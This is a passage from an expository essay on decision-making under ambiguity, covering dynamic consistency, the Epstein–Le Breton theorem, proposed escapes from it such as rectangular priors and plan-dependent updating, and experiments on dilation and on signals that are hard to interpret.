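Joyce's reply is a good answer to the charge that the beliefs are absurd. White could also ask why you don't adopt the wide range before the toss, since you know you will have it afterwards. The ranges after "p" and "not p" look the same, but under any one prior the chances of heads in the two cases add up to 1, so before the toss they average to exactly 1/2. The reply doesn't help with the ticket, because a worst-case agent who adopts the wide range, however reasonable it may be, will still buy at $40 and sell at $21.

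### Epstein and Le Breton's theorem

Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that agents without a single probability measure face this kind of difficulty in general. They considered agents who satisfy Savage's axioms apart from the sure-thing principle and who are dynamically consistent, meaning that they still want to carry out their plans when new information arrives. They also assumed that these agents still have beliefs after learning that an event has occurred, in the sense that their choices between bets reflect a ranking of the remaining possibilities by likelihood. Under these conditions, the agents must be probabilistically sophisticated and update by Bayes' rule.

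We can see why by returning to P4*. Let A and B be events that cannot occur together, and suppose the agent learns that one of them has occurred. They then choose whether to receive the better of two prizes if A occurred or if B did. If this choice reflects only which event they think more likely, it can't depend on the prizes, or on what they would have received if neither event had occurred. An agent who carries out their plans must make the same choice before learning anything, so the earlier choice can't depend on these things either, as P4* requires.

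The agent with the linked coins would rather bet on heads on the first coin than on "same", and on tails on the first coin than on "different". Suppose the agent learns that the second coin has landed tails. "Same" now wins only if the first coin landed tails, and "different" only if it landed heads. To keep both preferences, the agent would have to prefer a bet on heads to a bet on tails on the first coin, and also the reverse. Yet the agent has no reason to abandon either preference after learning that the second coin landed tails, because the two bets in each pair would have paid the same if it had landed heads.

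The theorem doesn't exclude Hugo, because he satisfies P4*. He can carry out his plans if the prizes he has missed still affect how much risk he takes but not what he believes. If missed prizes couldn't affect his choices at all, carrying out every plan would force him to obey the sure-thing principle and give up Allais's choices.

### Ways round the theorem

One way to keep several priors is to require consistency only for the information the agent expects, and to restrict the set of priors to suit that information. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that worst-case agents who update each prior by Bayes' rule are dynamically consistent in this sense if their set of priors is "rectangular", meaning that it includes every combination of a belief about what they will learn and a belief they might hold afterwards.

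For the ticket, let s be the chance of heads on the second coin after the first lands heads, and t the chance after it lands tails. If both run from 0.2 to 0.8, a rectangular set must include every combination of s and t, so the overall chance of heads on the second coin, (s + t)/2, also runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent therefore refuses the ticket from the start and has no plan to reverse. But they no longer treat the second coin as fair, although they know that it is. If they do treat it as fair, t must equal 1 − s, and a rectangular set can then contain only one value of each. An agent who knows both coins' chances, and expects to see one coin before the other, can therefore use this solution only by giving up their doubt about how the coins are related.

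The order of the information matters. If the agent first learns whether the coins match, the second coin still has an even chance of heads after either answer, and the agent keeps to the plan to buy the ticket. The agent's set of priors is already rectangular for this order of information.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead let the agent's updated beliefs depend on their earlier plan. After heads, for example, the agent could drop values of r below 0.2, so that the ticket is still worth at least $40. After tails, they could drop values above 0.3, with the same effect. This agent buys as planned and has no reason to avoid looking. But someone who sees the first coin land heads and then gets an unexpected offer of the same ticket had no earlier plan, and may refuse it. Two people with the same information and the same options may choose differently because of what they planned for a case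 that didn't occur. This approach gives up consequentialism, the principle that only what can still happen should matter.

Another possibility is to accept that agents sometimes change their minds, and to suppose that they plan for it. Siniscalchi defends this kind of behaviour in *Two out of three ain't bad*, and elsewhere developed a theory of agents who foresee their own reversals and choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Such an agent pays up to $10 to cover the first coin, or pays to commit to buying the ticket, so they give up dynamic consistency but anticipate the consequences.

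An agent can also leave some options unranked, as under Bewley's rule. *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019) describes the link between dynamic consistency and updating every prior in this case as a kind of folk theorem. Before the toss, the agent prefers buying the ticket to refusing it, because the expected profit is $10 under every prior. After seeing the first coin, they can't rank the two, because the expected profit from buying could be anything from −$20 to $40, depending on the prior. As with Elga's bets, they could still carry out their plan, but if they keep what they have, they will miss the expected profit of $10.

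### Is aversion to information absurd?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that these consequences discredit the idea that Ellsberg's choices are rational. They said that accepting those choices means also accepting behaviour most economists would consider absurd, such as avoiding information or caring about irrelevant sunk costs. The escapes just described make the complaint easy to understand, since an agent who foresees their own reversals pays not to see a coin, and an agent who protects an earlier plan lets a possibility that has already been ruled out affect what they do now.

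They also objected that what the theories call beliefs are not beliefs in economists' usual sense, because there is no useful way to update them. They preferred to explain Ellsberg's choices as a mistake. In ordinary life, other people can often manipulate unknown odds, so it makes sense to avoid such odds, and people may carry this habit into experiments where nobody can cheat them.

Siniscalchi replied that an agent who refuses free information is trading it off against commitment. Information has some value even to an agent who dislikes ambiguity, but it can also make them abandon a good plan. If the agent could commit in advance to buying the ticket, seeing the first coin would do no harm, and they would have no reason to pay for a cover. People who expect to lose their resolve pay for commitment in other situations too, and we don't usually call them irrational. But in those situations,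 people are often tempted because what they want changes. This agent wants only money throughout, so a critic can fairly ask why they don't just do what they planned.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed that existing theories had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but proposed that a rational agent should look for robust options rather than unambiguous ones. Whether an option is robust depends on the other options available, so he argued that such an agent may legitimately violate standard requirements of consistent choice.

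The same issue of *Economics and Philosophy* (2009) included Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's defence of people who lack probabilities. Even if Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right about rationality, people may behave as these theories predict. Experiments can test whether they avoid information, or value a bet less after receiving it.

### Signals that are hard to interpret

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a high rate of serious illness among confirmed cases could mean that the virus was very dangerous, or that only very sick people were being tested. *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* (Epstein and Halevy, 2023) uses this example to introduce an experiment on information whose link to the truth is unclear.

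Each subject chose to bet on red or black for a prize of $20. The urn held ten balls, and was equally likely to contain nine red and one black or nine black and one red. Epstein and Halevy measured each subject's matching probability, which is the known chance of winning $20 that the subject found as good as the bet. The researchers then described a second urn, with the same ten balls plus equal numbers of extra red and black ones, and asked for the matching probability twice more, once supposing that a ball drawn from this second urn was red and once supposing that it was black.

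In the control group, subjects knew that the second urn had five extra balls of each colour. Someone betting on red should then raise the probability of red to 0.66 after seeing red and lower it to 0.34 after seeing black. In the other group, there were either no extra balls or 45 of each colour, and subjects had no information about which was more likely. The probability of red after seeing red is 0.82 with no extra balls and 0.53 with 45 of each colour.

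Each draw has an even chance of being red, but the agent is unsure how the draws are related. Here r is either 0.41 or about 0.27. Both are above the value for independence, so the experiment doesn't produce dilation. It tests a more basic requirement, that the probabilities of winning after a favourable and an unfavourable signal average to the original 1/2. This must hold for anyone with a single prior, whatever they believe about the extra balls. A worst-case agent instead uses the lower probability after each signal, 0.53 if it is favourable and 0.18 if it is unfavourable, and these average to about 0.36.

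Epstein and Halevy recruited 154 people and analysed 129. They excluded those who switched back and forth in the choice lists or valued the bet more after an unfavourable signal than after a favourable one. They counted the average as equal to the original value if the two were within 2.5 percentage points.

| Average matching probability after the signals | Clear signal (60 people) | Unclear signal (69 people) |
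|---|---|---|
| Lower than before | 20% | 32% |
| About equal | 50% | 32% |
| Higher than before | 30% | 36% |

Unclear signals made people significantly less likely to update as a Bayesian would, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people whose average was below the original value. But more people in the unclear group had an average above that value than below it, so the result isn't evidence that most people expect the worst. Half of the control group also departed from Bayes' rule, even though they knew exactly how the two urns were related.

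The original bet was a two-stage draw, and people who valued it at about 1/2 were more likely to update like Bayesians. In the unclear group, 16 of these 32 people did so, compared with 6 of the other 37. In the control group, the figures were 21 of 30 and 9 of 30. Some people who seem to react to doubt may therefore have trouble combining probabilities, as in the experiments on compound lotteries. Epstein and Halevy reply that random calculation errors should cancel out in the average. This doesn't rule out systematic errors, which the unclear signal may encourage because people have to think about four possible urns instead of two.

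### Messages that may be true or false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019) tested dilation directly in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*. Subjects could win $20 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. The computer drew the ball, and also drew a chip from a bag of chips in two colours, in unknown proportions. It then told the subject the ball's true colour if the chip was one colour, and the wrong colour if the chip was the other.

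Subjects know the odds for the ball and the odds for the message, but not how the two are related. Suppose a subject thinks the message has between a 20% and an 80% chance of being true. If the message is "red", the chance that the ball is red also lies between 20% and 80%. An agent who judges bets by the worst case should therefore value the bet less after either message, and should pay not to receive one. An agent who judges bets by the best case should value the bet more after either message, and should pay to receive one.

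Shishkin and Ortoleva ran the experiment with 91 Princeton students in February 2019 and analysed the answers of 89. They classified the students by how much each valued bets on a known urn compared with bets on an unknown one. They then compared how much the students valued the known-urn bet with and without a message.

| Attitude to the unknown urn | People | Value fell after the message | No change | Value rose |
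|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 35 | 31% | 57% | 11% |
| Neutral | 37 | 3% | 68% | 30% |
| Seeking | 17 | 12% | 29% | 59% |

Most people who disliked the unknown urn didn't value the bet any less after the message. About half of them valued receiving a message at roughly zero, and 37% would give up some prize money to avoid one. Those who liked the unknown urn tended to value the bet more after the message, by $1 at the median. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023) reported the same main finding in the published version of the paper.

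Measurement error makes the result for the averse group more convincing. Both comparisons use the value people gave the known-urn bet without a message. Someone who overstates that value by mistake will look more averse to the unknown urn, and their value for the bet will also seem to fall after the message. Error should therefore have made dilation look more common in this group than it was. The same error weakens the result for the seeking group, because someone who understates that value will seem both to like ambiguity and to value the bet more after the message.

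The results are evidence against the model in which agents expect the worst and update every prior. They fit Hanany and Klibanoff's rule, under which a worst-case agent keeps to a plan that protects them from the unknown bag. Shishkin and Ortoleva also suggest that people may ignore messages that would only make them worse off. That would explain why many wouldn't pay to avoid a message, since they could ignore it instead. A simpler possibility is that some subjects saw no reason to think the message more likely to be true than false, and so treated it as worthless.

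The subjects also bet on an urn whose contents were unknown, where dilation needn't occur. Suppose one prior gives red a 30% chance and the message a 70% chance of being true, while another reverses these figures. If the message is "red", both priors give red a probability of 1/2, so its probability is no longer ambiguous. If the message is the other colour, the range widens from 0.3–0.7 to about 0.16–0.84. In these questions, 34% of the averse group valued the bet more after the message and 17% valued it less, so people don't generally ignore such messages.

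Other experiments have found that people react to the reliability of information, though these experiments did not test dilation. According to Shishkin and Ortoleva, Yucheng Liang found that people respond too little to information of uncertain reliability, especially when it is good news. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) reports an experiment with three messages, one of which was informative. In an earlier version of that study, people's reactions depended on their attitude to ambiguity, and were similar whether the reliability of a message was unknown or depended on a draw in stages with known odds.

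*An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity* (Wada and Kato, 2024) tested for dilation in repeated draws from one unknown urn. In the experiment, 66 students in Japan priced a bet on a known urn, a bet on the unknown urn, and a bet on the unknown urn after someone had drawn a ball from it, shown its colour and put it back. In the paper's model, people who price the unknown urn below the known one should lower their price further after seeing a ball of either colour, but these people tended to raise it. A second experiment with 41 students gave a similar result.

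However, the price of the unknown urn without information enters both comparisons, with opposite signs. If the three prices were unrelated and equally varied, this alone would produce a correlation of −0.5. The test statistics from the first experiment imply correlations of about −0.52 after one colour and −0.45 after the other, so noise could account for the whole pattern. In the second experiment, Wada and Kato also asked people how they felt about the bet. One of the 41 said that seeing the first ball had made the next colour harder to predict, and nine said so after the second ball. Wada and Kato take this as an indirect sign of dilation. But 16 people had expected the opposite colour after the first ball, and may just have been surprised when it didn't appear.
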